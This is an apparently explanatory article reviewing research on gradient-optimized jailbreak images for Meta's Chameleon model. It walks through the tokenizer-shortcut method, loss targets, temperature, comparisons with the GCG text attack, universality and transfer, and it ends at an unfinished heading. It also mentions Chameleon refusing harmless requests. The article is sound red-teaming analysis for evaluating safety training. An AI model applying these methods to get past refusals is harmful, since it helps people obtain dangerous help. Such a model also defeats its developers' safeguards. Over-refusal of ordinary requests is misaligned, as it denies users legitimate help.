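# Gradient-based jailbreak images for early-fusion multimodal models such as Chameleon

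## How Chameleon turns images into tokens, and why this blocks gradient attacks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained AI model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The best-known jailbreaks are text, such as a role-play scenario or a string of odd characters found by a search program. If a model accepts images, an image can also jailbreak it. Anyone with the model's weights can try to compute such an image using gradients, which developers also use to train neural networks.

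Jailbreak images are easy to make with gradients for many models, but the standard method fails on Meta's Chameleon because Chameleon converts every image into a sequence of discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through that conversion. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) presents a way around this and the first end-to-end gradient attack on a model of this kind.

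### Following a gradient back to the pixels

To compute an adversarial image, an attacker first chooses a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. For jailbreaks, the target is usually the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is", and the loss is low when the model assigns that opening high probability. The attacker only needs to target the opening because, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue it unaided.

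The gradient of the loss gives one number per pixel value. Its sign shows whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows by how much. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss, runs the model again, and repeats this for hundreds of steps. In the version that Rando and colleagues use, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\text{image}_{t+1} = \text{image}_t - \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{image}_t}\right)$$

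Software computes the gradient by the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of all the layers between the pixels and the loss. If every route from the pixels runs through one layer whose slope is zero, the gradient is zero.

### Adapter-based models leave the path open

Gradient attacks are easy on adapter-based models, in which developers attach a separately trained image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small adapter network converts these into the kind of vector the language model normally uses for words. All of these vectors are continuous, meaning their entries can take any value, so a slightly different picture gives slightly different vectors and a slightly different loss.

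Carlini and colleagues exploited this in 2023 against three open systems, LLaVA, Mini GPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. They made each system differentiable from the pixels to the output probabilities, started from random noise and ran at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on all three systems, though they counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen word or phrase anywhere, which is a low bar by later standards. The two text attacks they tried, using thirty tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot with alignment training.

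Carlini and colleagues found that this gap came from weak text attacks, rather than from language models being hard to attack through text. They tested two attacks on puzzles for the small model GPT-2 that brute force had already solved, and the better attack still missed nearly 90% of them. GCG, a stronger text search, appeared the next month. Text comes in discrete tokens, which cannot change by small amounts, and Chameleon turns images into discrete tokens too.

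### One image through Chameleon

Chameleon is an early-fusion model, which means Meta trained it from the start on text and images in one shared token sequence. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (Lee, Golden and colleagues, 2025) describes a single transformer, the standard language-model architecture, that handles text, code and images as discrete tokens. Meta trained it on roughly ten trillion tokens.

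A separate network, the image tokenizer, converts a picture into tokens for that sequence. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, lists the tokenizer's settings on its documentation page *Chameleon*. The software first resizes and crops the picture to 512 by 512 pixels. An encoder then compresses it into a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 vectors. Each vector contains 256 numbers and corresponds to a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels. Everything so far is continuous, as in an adapter-based model.

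The tokenizer then quantizes the encoder vectors using a codebook, a fixed list of 8,192 vectors that are also 256 numbers long. It replaces each encoder vector with the index of the nearest codebook entry. The result is a sequence of 1,024 integers in row-by-row order, which Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024) call the de facto standard in *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens*. Each integer corresponds to one token in a vocabulary of 65,536 that covers both text and images. The language model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, just as it does for a fragment of a word. One image takes up a quarter of Chameleon's 4,096-token context.

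The tokenizer discards a great deal of image data. An index into a list of 8,192 entries carries 13 bits, while the raw pixels of a 16-by-16 colour patch take up 6,144 bits. Vast numbers of different images therefore produce the same tokens.

### Why the gradient vanishes

In a one-dimensional version of the problem, the encoder outputs a single number and the codebook has two entries, 0 and 1. An output of 0.3 is nearer to 0, so the tokenizer picks 0. If the attacker changes some pixels and the output rises to 0.4, the tokenizer still picks 0, so the language model receives the same input and the loss doesn't change. The slope of the loss is therefore zero at 0.3, and also at 0.1 and 0.45. At 0.5 the tokenizer's choice switches to 1 and the loss may jump, in which case its slope there is undefined.

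Code 1 might be the one the attacker needs, but the attacker can't tell this from the gradient at 0.3. An adapter-based model would pass the value 0.3 itself to the language model, so a step to 0.4 would slightly raise or lower the loss.

The same thing happens in 256 dimensions. Write $h_i$ for the encoder's vector at position $i$ and $e_k$ for the codebook entries. The token is then

$$q_i = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert_2$$

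Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, describe this function as piecewise constant. It divides the space into cells, one around each codebook entry, and every vector inside a cell gets the same token. If $v$ stands for the vectors that the language model looks up for its tokens, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{image}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial\,\text{image}}$$

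and the middle factor is zero inside every cell. The update rule takes the sign of zero and leaves the image as it was, at step 1 and at step 500.

An attacker cannot feasibly try every token sequence, because there are $8{,}192^{1{,}024}$ of them, a number with about four thousand digits. The attacker would also need to find an image that the encoder maps to the chosen sequence.

Small changes to an image can still change its tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that a vector near the edge of its cell needs only a slight push to get a different token. Changes useful to an attacker may well exist, but the gradient can't be used to find them.

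People who build tokenizers have long faced the same problem, since training an encoder also requires gradients. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), which introduced the VQ-VAE design that Chameleon's tokenizer follows, notes that the lookup has "no real gradient". During training, the VQ-VAE copies the gradient from the lookup's output directly to its input. Rando and colleagues instead replace the lookup with a small differentiable network.

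### How many models have this step

Chameleon was the only open family of early-fusion models when Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, and they expected more to follow soon. More did, but discrete image tokens have not become the norm. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) finds that these tokens are typical of "unified" models that process images and text as one discrete sequence, but less common in models that only interpret images. *From Models to Systems* (2026), a survey of efficient multimodal learning, notes that many multimodal models already rely on continuous embeddings.

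Unified models have partly moved away from quantization. According to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), early ones quantized images, while newer hybrids such as Transfusion combine discrete text prediction with continuous diffusion for images. *UniSpace* (2026) describes a split field and discusses BAGEL, which interprets images using vision-encoder features and generates them using a separate set of latent vectors. Meta's August 2026 open model, Muse Glimmer, also has no image codebook. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that a two-billion-parameter encoder produces features that a final layer projects into the text decoder's embedding space. The older method of Carlini and colleagues should work on such a model without any special workaround, at least as far as gradients are concerned.

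Fewer models use discrete image tokens, but work on them is active. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, place Emu3 and UniAR in this group, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues add 4M-21, FuseLIP and a language model built on the UniTok tokenizer. Critics have usually complained that quantization loses detail, such as small print. Zou and colleagues address this by giving each patch sixteen codebooks instead of one. They report the first discrete-token model that is competitive with Qwen3-VL, a strong model that uses continuous image vectors. Their tokenizer still picks the nearest entry in each codebook, so the gradient disappears there too, and more models will have this obstacle to gradient attacks if the approach spreads.

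The label "early fusion" no longer reliably indicates whether a model quantizes images. Rando and colleagues used it for models that tokenize everything, while Zou and colleagues apply it to recent pretraining work by the Qwen and Kimi teams, which they list separately from the discrete-token models. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that these newer models skip quantization. To know whether the problem applies to a given model, one has to check how it processes image inputs.

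### The released models and the assumed attacker

Meta released Chameleon on 18 June 2024 in two sizes, 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, under a research-only licence (Meta, 2024). Meta lists the larger model as 30 billion in the model card (Meta, 2024), and Rando and colleagues also call it Chameleon-30B. The public models accept text and images but produce only text, because Meta did not release the image generator.

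The public Chameleon models also refuse many requests. Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* reported that Meta had deliberately raised the safety level of the public version. In tests by Rando and colleagues, the 7B model refused 77.5% of harmful requests when no attack was used, and the 30B model refused 98.8%. Chameleon often refused harmless instructions too, which the researchers attributed to the chosen trade-off between safety and usefulness.

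Their threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and wants, has these parts:

- The attacker has white-box access, meaning the model's weights and gradients.
- The goal is one universal image that unlocks the model for any harmful request. The researchers also ran direct attacks, in which they optimized a separate image for each request.
- The image may be distorted without limit and need not look like anything.
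- The text states the harmful request in full, so the image carries no part of it.

The last condition allows a fair comparison with text attacks, but it excludes attacks that split a request between text and image. Letting the attacker distort the image freely makes sense if the attacker is the user, who doesn't need to hide the distortion from anyone. It makes less sense in another case that Carlini and colleagues describe, in which a third party plants malicious content in material that an honest user passes to a model, because the user might notice a visibly garbled image.

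White-box access is the most generous of the four assumptions. Someone who has the weights can also weaken a model's refusals by editing its internal activations, without using an image. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that the method enables nothing dangerous that isn't already possible with existing attacks or open models without safeguards. The results are more informative as a worst-case test of Chameleon's safety training than as an estimate of what ordinary users could do.

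### What counts as a success

Rando and colleagues took their requests from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Just over half of the behaviours are original, and the rest come from earlier collections. The benchmark is text-only, which suits a threat model in which the text contains the whole request. Rando and colleagues optimized their universal images on 20 of the prompts and tested on the other 80.

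Two judge models then grade each response. One checks whether the response is unsafe, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts that get an unsafe response. The other checks whether the response is a refusal, which gives the refusal rate. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a response can be evasive or rambling without being unsafe or a refusal. With no attack, Chameleon-7B gave unsafe responses to 2.5% of the test prompts and refused 77.5%, so at least a fifth of its responses were neither. A fall in refusals is therefore weaker evidence of a jailbreak than a rise in unsafe responses.

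Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, as the safety judge after comparing six candidates on 300 examples against the majority vote of three human experts. It agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, wrongly flagging 11.6% of the acceptable responses and missing 5.5% of the harmful ones. A crude rule that searches for set phrases agreed only 56% of the time. The 2.5% baseline on Chameleon means that the judge rarely mistakes the model's ordinary responses for jailbreaks, but garbled or half-compliant responses under attack are harder to judge.

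The sample size matters at least as much. With 80 test prompts, each prompt changes the success rate by 1.25 percentage points. A success rate near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, so a gap of a few points between two attacks on this test is weak evidence that one is better.

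## The tokenizer shortcut: a differentiable stand-in for quantization

Rando and colleagues got gradients past Chameleon's tokenizer by adapting a technique from 2018, when several research groups were trying to protect image classifiers with steps that have no usable gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the attacker's gradients unusable, and they broke six of these completely and one partially.

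Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker use gradients against a model that has a non-differentiable layer. In the forward pass, which computes the model's output, the attacker runs the real model, including that layer. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker uses the slope of a smooth function whose outputs are close to the layer's. The loss is therefore exact, but the direction of the next step is approximate, so BPDA often takes more steps than an ordinary gradient attack.

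One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, closely resembles an image tokenizer. It converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slightly different value usually gives the same row. The designers' own attack on the defense reduced a model's accuracy only to 50%. Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard step with a ramp in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 1%, with half the distortion.

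### The straight-through estimator

The simplest smooth substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1 everywhere. Using it is a special case of BPDA, though the technique predates BPDA. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named it the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to Geoffrey Hinton. They needed it to train artificial neurons that output either 0 or 1, and they called it biased, meaning its errors don't average out to zero.

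In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the tokenizer turns an output of 0.3 into 0. Suppose the loss would fall if the language model received something slightly above 0. The straight-through estimator applies the slope of the loss at 0 to the encoder's output as if the tokenizer weren't there, so the attacker's updates push 0.3 up to 0.4 and then past 0.5, where the token switches to 1. This helps only if the loss is lower at 1 than at 0, which the slope at 0 doesn't guarantee.

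VQ-VAE training uses the same gradient-copying trick. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* explains that the copied gradient is useful because the encoder's output and the decoder's input share the same space. In Chameleon, the language model's token vectors have 4,096 numbers and the encoder's vectors have 256, so an attacker can't copy the gradient directly and needs a function that maps one space to the other. Rando and colleagues trained such a function and called it a tokenizer shortcut.

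### Two versions of the shortcut

The tokenizer shortcut has two versions, both small two-layer neural networks. Each takes the encoder's vectors just before quantization and passes its output to the language model in place of the real tokens.

The embedding shortcut directly outputs a 4,096-number vector, an estimate of the one the language model would have looked up for the real token.

The 1-hot shortcut outputs a score for every image token and converts the scores into probabilities. Its name comes from the usual way of writing a definite choice as a vector, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. The language model then receives an average of its own token vectors, weighted by the probabilities:

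$$v = \sum_k p_k E_k$$

Here $E_k$ is the language model's vector for token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability that the shortcut assigns to that token. If one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, the average equals the vector that an ordinary lookup would return.

Rando and colleagues trained both networks on images from MIMIC-IT, a public dataset of images and videos paired with instructions. The training needs no human labels, because the real tokenizer assigns the correct token to each encoder vector. Each image gives 1,024 such pairs of vector and token. The 1-hot shortcut is trained as an ordinary classifier, with a cross-entropy loss that is high when the network gives the correct token a low probability.

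Training for the embedding shortcut compares the network's output with the correct vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers write that training minimizes this similarity, but that would teach the network to output vectors pointing opposite to the correct ones, so they presumably maximized it. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so this objective alone doesn't force the output to be as long as a real token vector.

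Once trained, the shortcut stays fixed and only the pixels change. In the chain rule, the derivative of this small network replaces the real tokenizer's derivative, which is zero.

Rando and colleagues used the shortcut in both the forward and backward passes, whereas BPDA uses its approximation only in the backward pass. As a result, the language model never received a real image token during the attack.

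### The loss and the update

The loss is the one that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), their search for jailbreak text. For a universal image $x$ it can be written as

$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{20} \log P(t_j \mid x, r_j)$$

where $r_j$ is one of the 20 harmful requests used for optimization and $t_j$ is the opening of a compliant reply to it. $P(t_j \mid x, r_j)$ is the probability that the model, given the image and the request, produces that opening word for word. It equals the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. In a direct attack the sum has a single term.

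The negative logarithm turns a high probability into a low loss. An opening with probability 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. Requests that the model still refuses therefore make up most of the loss.

The paper's formula has a product over the requests instead of a sum. A product of the losses would make little sense, because it would fall to nearly zero as soon as the model complied with one request, even if it refused the other nineteen. This is probably a notation error, since the logarithm of a product of probabilities is a sum of logarithms. GCG also sums the losses when it optimizes one text for several requests.

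The attacker lowers this loss with the signed update from the previous section. That update keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

### Why the 1-hot shortcut needs a temperature

The training of the 1-hot shortcut creates a difficulty. The better the network imitates the tokenizer's hard choices, the closer its output comes to the flat steps that it should replace. Rando and colleagues dealt with this by raising the temperature of the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. With scores $z_k$ and temperature $T$,

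$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the scores and spreads the probability over more tokens. The slope of a token's probability with respect to its own score is $p_k(1-p_k)/T$.

Take three tokens with scores of 12, 4 and 2. The temperature changes the probabilities and the slope for the top token as follows:

| Temperature | Top token | Runner-up | Third token | Slope for the top token |
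| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

At temperature 1, the network puts almost all the probability on one token, so a small change in its scores hardly affects what the language model receives. At temperature 6, the same small change has more than 90 times the effect.

Temperature changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size. The signed update discards the size, so the steeper slope can't fully explain why temperature matters, though very small numbers can cause rounding errors. When the attacker differentiates the weighted average, each token contributes in proportion to its probability. At temperature 1, the runner-up counts about seven times as much as the third token, but at temperature 6 it counts only 1.4 times as much. The gradient at the higher temperature therefore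 carries information about several possible replacements instead of little more than the nearest one.

Temperature had a large effect on the attack. On Chameleon-7B, the 1-hot shortcut succeeded 12.9% of the time at temperature 1, 71.3% at temperature 6 and 25.6% at temperature 10. Some drop at high temperatures is unsurprising, since even in the three-token example the slope is lower at 10 than at 6. The real shortcut averages over 8,192 tokens, so at a high temperature thousands of unlikely tokens each get a little of the probability. The average then depends less on the picture and doesn't resemble any particular token.

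### The choice of target opening

Rando and colleagues also varied the opening of the reply that the image had to elicit. When the target was only "Sure", the success rate was 18.8% with the embedding shortcut and 13.8% with the 1-hot shortcut. When the target also restated the request, the rates were 70.0% and 71.3%.

Zou and colleagues explain in the GCG paper that an adversarial text could make "Sure" likely just by changing the subject, for instance by instructing the model to ignore the request and tell a joke. The loss would be low, but the model wouldn't give a harmful answer. A target that repeats the request avoids this, because the model can't easily produce it without taking up the request.

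They expected this to be a danger mainly for text attacks, because specifying only the first token had often been enough in the earlier image attacks by Carlini and colleagues, and an image gives the attacker far more to adjust than a short text does. Chameleon doesn't fit that pattern. One possible reason is that the test is stricter. The judge in the Chameleon experiments checks for an unsafe answer instead of a chosen phrase, so a reply that starts with "Sure" and then drifts off doesn't count as a success.

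The researchers also tried adding a second term to the loss to lower the probability of a refusal, but it didn't help. This is plausible because probabilities sum to 1, so a model that is very likely to start with a compliant sentence is already unlikely to start with a refusal.

Rando and colleagues appear to have compared temperatures and targets on the same 80 prompts they used for the main results. The setting that scores best on one set of prompts tends to score slightly lower on new ones, so the 71.3% is probably a little too high. This bias can't account for a gap as wide as 12.9% against 71.3%, but it matters more for close comparisons, such as 71.3% for one shortcut and 70.0% for the other, a difference of one prompt.

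### Results with the real tokenizer restored

All the success rates so far come from a modified Chameleon, in which the shortcut still stood in for quantization when the researchers tested the image. Anyone who gave the same image to the model as Meta released it would run it through the real tokenizer. Rando and colleagues tested this case as well:

| Target and tokenizer used in the test | Embedding shortcut | 1-hot shortcut |
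| --- | --- | --- |
| "Sure" only, shortcut in place | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| Opening with context, shortcut in place | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Opening with context, real tokenizer | 0% | 47.5% |

The embedding images no longer do better than no image at all. The 1-hot images lose a third of their successes but still work on 38 of the 80 prompts (47.5%). Even with a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points, this is far above the 2.5% baseline.

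An embedding image tests how well the safety training of Chameleon's language model holds up when the model receives arbitrary continuous vectors, as the language model in an adapter-based system does. Only the 1-hot shortcut produced images that jailbreak the released model, though someone with the weights could install the embedding shortcut permanently and use an embedding image that way.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the loss is 2 if the language model receives 0 and 3 if it receives 1, but would be 1 if it received 0.5. With a shortcut in the forward pass, the search settles at 0.5, for a loss of 1. But the real tokenizer can pass on only 0 or 1, so the true loss is at least 2.

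The embedding shortcut leaves the most room for this because its output isn't tied to the vectors of real tokens. The search can move to regions of the 4,096-dimensional space where no token lies. The 1-hot shortcut always outputs an average of real token vectors, which limits how far the search can move from them, but at temperature 6 the average can still be some distance from every token. In the three-token example, nearly a third of the weight falls on tokens that the real tokenizer would drop.

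A second source of error is probably the shortcuts' training data. Rando and colleagues trained both networks on ordinary pictures, but an image optimized without a distortion limit can look unlike any of them. Neither network was trained to predict the tokenizer's output for such images, and the search favors any prediction error that lowers the loss.

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* describes a similar problem in training a tokenizer. The researchers tried a soft version of quantization that would gradually harden, but the decoder always learned to undo the softening, so "no actual quantisation took place". For text attacks, Zou and colleagues tested two earlier methods that use gradients more directly than GCG does, one of them based on a softened choice between tokens. Neither method got the model to produce a target string exactly, while GCG did so for 88 of 100 strings. Exact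 matches are a different measure from a judge's verdict, but given these earlier failures, 47.5% looks fairly good for a search over softened tokens.

A lower temperature would bring the averages closer to real tokens but lose the useful gradients that made temperature 6 work. A known compromise is to start at a high temperature and reduce it during the search. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* mentions this schedule for training other discrete models, where the gradients are biased but steady at the start and unbiased but noisy at the end. An attacker could try the same with the 1-hot shortcut.

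BPDA suggests a more basic change, which is to use the substitute only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that a substitute used in both passes was either completely ineffective or "many times less effective" than one used only in the backward pass. In their example, using it in both passes still worked, but less well, against thermometer encoding, the defense that turns pixel values into discrete codes. The two shortcuts fit this warning well, since one fails completely on the real tokenizer and the other loses much of its effect.

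Rando and colleagues don't report results for a version that uses the shortcut only in the backward pass. The language model would then receive real tokens at every step, so the attacker would always know the true loss and could keep the best image found so far. The solution at 0.5 in the example could not arise. Bhagwatkar and colleagues later showed that this approach can work on some other models with discrete image tokens, which they attacked through the real quantizer with a straight-through estimator. It might still do worse on Chameleon, because the approximate gradients could point the wrong way too often, especially when a small change to the pixels switches many of the 1,024 tokens at once.

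The 47.5% is therefore better treated as a lower limit on what gradient attacks can achieve against the released Chameleon-7B than as a measure of the model's resistance. Another reason is Athalye and colleagues' view that falling short of 100% with unlimited distortion is a sign that an attack needs improving. However, they had in mind attacks optimized for each input separately. A universal image also has to work on requests that were not used to optimize it, so even an excellent one might not reach 100%.

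## How the images compared with text attacks, on new prompts and on other models

Rando and colleagues compared the images with GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text. They ran GCG on Chameleon-7B with the same 80 prompts and the same kind of target opening as the image attack.

### One step of GCG

GCG adds a short string of tokens to the user's request without changing the request itself. In the Chameleon runs, the string was 20 tokens long. As Zou and colleagues describe it, each step starts by representing the token at each position as a one-hot vector and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector's entries. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if a different token took that position.

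The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. On Chameleon, it shortlisted the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, or 5,120 possible swaps. GCG then picked 512 candidates at random, ran the model on each resulting string and kept the string with the lowest loss.

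GCG measures the loss on real tokens at every step, so a bad gradient estimate wastes some candidates but can't lead the search to inputs the released model would never receive, the way the tokenizer shortcut did. But each step takes 512 forward passes, compared with one for the image attack.

### Direct attacks on Chameleon-7B

In a direct attack, each of the 80 prompts gets its own image or its own string:

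| Attack | Unsafe responses | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| GCG | 63.8% | 22.5% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 16.3% |
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 13.8% |

The best image attack succeeded on 57 prompts, and GCG, a text attack, succeeded on 51. Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform text attacks, but a gap at least this wide would appear in roughly three out of ten such experiments even if the two attacks were equally good. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates, about 60–80% and 53–73%, overlap for most of their length.

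The researchers tested both attacks on the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive. Even then, the images' advantage would be significant at the usual 5% level only if they worked on every prompt where GCG worked and on six more. The image attack also had an advantage because the researchers tuned it, apparently on these same prompts, and they report no similar tuning for GCG.

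The table's text and image results also come from two different models. GCG's strings need no shortcut, so its 63.8% success rate is for Chameleon as Meta released it. The image results come from the modified model, and the best image attack succeeds 47.5% of the time with the real tokenizer restored. It succeeds on 13 fewer prompts than GCG, and equally good attacks would produce a gap that wide only about 4% of the time. The evidence that text does better on the released model is stronger than the evidence that images do better on the modified one, though neither is overwhelming.

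This is a modest result for images, given how much more information they can carry. Twenty tokens from Chameleon's vocabulary carry at most 320 bits, while 1,024 image tokens carry up to about 13,300. The extra capacity evidently doesn't help much when the attacker has only an approximate gradient to guide the search.

### The compute estimate

Rando and colleagues also write that the images need a third of the compute. They counted token operations, meaning one token passing once through the model, and assumed that a backward operation costs three times as much as a forward one. Successful attacks of both kinds took around 100 steps. Redoing the arithmetic from those figures gives:

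| | Image attack | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per pass | 1,024 | 20 |
| Forward passes per step | 1 | 512 |
| Forward operations in 100 steps | 102,400 | 1,024,000 |
| Backward operations in 100 steps | 102,400 | 2,000 |
| Total, in forward operations | 409,600 | 1,030,000 |

The published count is 20,000 backward operations for GCG, but 100 steps on 20 tokens make 2,000. The error hardly changes the comparison, because forward passes make up nearly all of GCG's computation. GCG takes about 2.5 times as much computation as the image attack with the corrected numbers and 2.65 times as much with the published ones, which the researchers round up to 3.

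The images' compute advantage also depends on stopping early. The researchers set the full runs at 500 steps for images and 200 for GCG. By the same method of counting, those take almost the same number of operations, 2.05 million and 2.06 million. An attacker saves compute only by checking during the run whether the image already works, and those checks also take compute.

The estimate leaves out some computation, and the largest omission favors GCG. The model has to process the request and the target opening as well as the tokens under attack, and GCG repeats this 512 times per step. If the request and target opening add 40 tokens to each pass, the image attack needs 4% more compute, GCG needs three times as much as before, and the ratio rises from 2.5 to about 7. A careful GCG implementation could avoid some of the extra compute by storing the model's intermediate results for tokens that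 come before the string.

On the other hand, the count excludes the image encoder, which has to run forward and backward at every step, and the training of the shortcut, though an attacker can train the shortcut once and reuse it for many images. Rando and colleagues add that they optimized neither method for efficiency. Text attacks may well need several times as much compute per success as images on the modified model, but the figure of 3 is too uncertain to apply to other setups.

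### Text attacks have improved since

GCG dates from July 2023, and better text optimizers now exist. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) gave 14 text optimizers the same compute budget on four open language models and ranked them by the loss they reached. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, and one of its variants averaged about 3, a statistically significant improvement. The ranking by loss closely matched a ranking by how harmful the responses were.

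In the same test, a version that replaced the gradient with random numbers averaged about 5, almost the same as GCG. Much of GCG's strength on those models apparently comes from trying many candidates on the real model rather than from the gradient. If that also holds for Chameleon, the lack of a check against real tokens may have weakened the image attack more than its rough gradients did.

Other researchers changed the search's objective. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, rewarded harmful responses directly instead of targeting a fixed opening. This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on safety-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, report higher success rates and shorter optimization times for several GCG-based methods.

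These results suggest that 63.8% is a low estimate of how well text attacks could do on Chameleon, though they include no new measurement on that model. Image attacks might improve too, because the jailbreak images had the same kind of fixed target as GCG, and Geisler and colleagues found that their objective also helped a text attack that uses gradient descent.

### One image for many prompts

Rando and colleagues also made universal images and universal GCG strings from 1, 10 or 20 training prompts and tested them on the 80 others. The last row of the table is a baseline that edits the model instead of its input:

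| Attack | 1 training prompt | 10 training prompts | 20 training prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 31.3% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 27.5% | 53.8% | 51.3% |
| GCG | 17.5% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Refusal direction removed | 5.0% | 73.8% | 81.3% |

An image optimized on a single prompt worked on more than a quarter of the new prompts. Optimizing on 10 prompts worked much better than optimizing on one, but using 20 instead of 10 brought no further improvement for images or text.

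The 72.5% figure, also featured in the paper's abstract, comes from the embedding shortcut, so it describes Chameleon with its tokenizer bypassed. The researchers don't report how universal images do with the real tokenizer, but the direct embedding images all failed with it, so there is little reason to expect universal images to do better.

On the modified model, the embedding image succeeded on 58 prompts and GCG's best string on 40, a gap too wide to attribute to the choice of prompts. Surprisingly, the image also did about as well as 80 embedding images, each optimized for its own test prompt. One possible reason is that an image optimized for a single request can make a particular opening likely without changing what follows, whereas an image that has to work for ten requests must affect refusals more generally.

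The 1-hot images, the only kind known to still work with the real tokenizer, don't have this lead. Their best universal image succeeded on 43 prompts, three more than GCG. If a third of those successes failed with the real tokenizer, as happened with the direct 1-hot images, its success rate would be around 36%, clearly below GCG's 50%.

With GCG and 10 training prompts, the judges rated 50.0% of the responses as unsafe and 60.0% as refusals. Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, at least eight of the 80 responses counted as both. With 20 training prompts, refusals fell to 21.3%, but the share rated unsafe also fell, to 46.3%. Each entry in the table appears to come from a single image or string, and the margins of error for 80 prompts don't account for variation between optimization runs.

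The baseline in the last row finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and subtracts it while the model runs. With 20 training prompts it reached 81.3%, the best result in the table, and 2.5% of responses were refusals. It beat the embedding image by seven prompts, which could be chance. The researchers could not find a refusal direction using image inputs, so the baseline relies on text.

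### Images on models they were not made for

An attacker without access to a model's weights could optimize an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Rando and colleagues tried the universal images and strings from Chameleon-7B on Chameleon-30B and on LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model built on Llama 3:

| Attack | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.0% | 8.8% |
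| All six universal images | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG, 1 training prompt | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| GCG, 10 training prompts | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| GCG, 20 training prompts | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The images had no effect on Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA, they produced one more unsafe response than no attack, and all six scored the same, so the particular image probably made no difference. Direct images matched these results on both models.

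Half of these tests used embedding images, which already fail on Chameleon-7B's own tokenizer, so their failure on another model adds no information about transfer. Only the 1-hot images properly test transfer. The two Chameleon sizes probably use the same tokenizer. If so, the larger model would turn a 1-hot image into the same tokens as the smaller one, and the attack would fail because of how its language model responds to those tokens.

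Chameleon-30B is also hard to jailbreak by any method. It refuses nearly everything even without an attack, and GCG's best string got only five unsafe responses out of 80. Rando and colleagues report no images optimized on the 30B model itself, so their results don't show whether it resists jailbreak images in general or only those optimized on other models.

Text attacks transferred better to LLaVA, but erratically. The string from 10 training prompts reached 41.3%, while the one from 20 fell to 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack, so most of the apparent advantage comes from one string that happened to transfer well. The original GCG results were also uneven. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the GPT models were easier to attack because Vicuna, which they had used to make the strings,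 was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

### Does any jailbreak image transfer?

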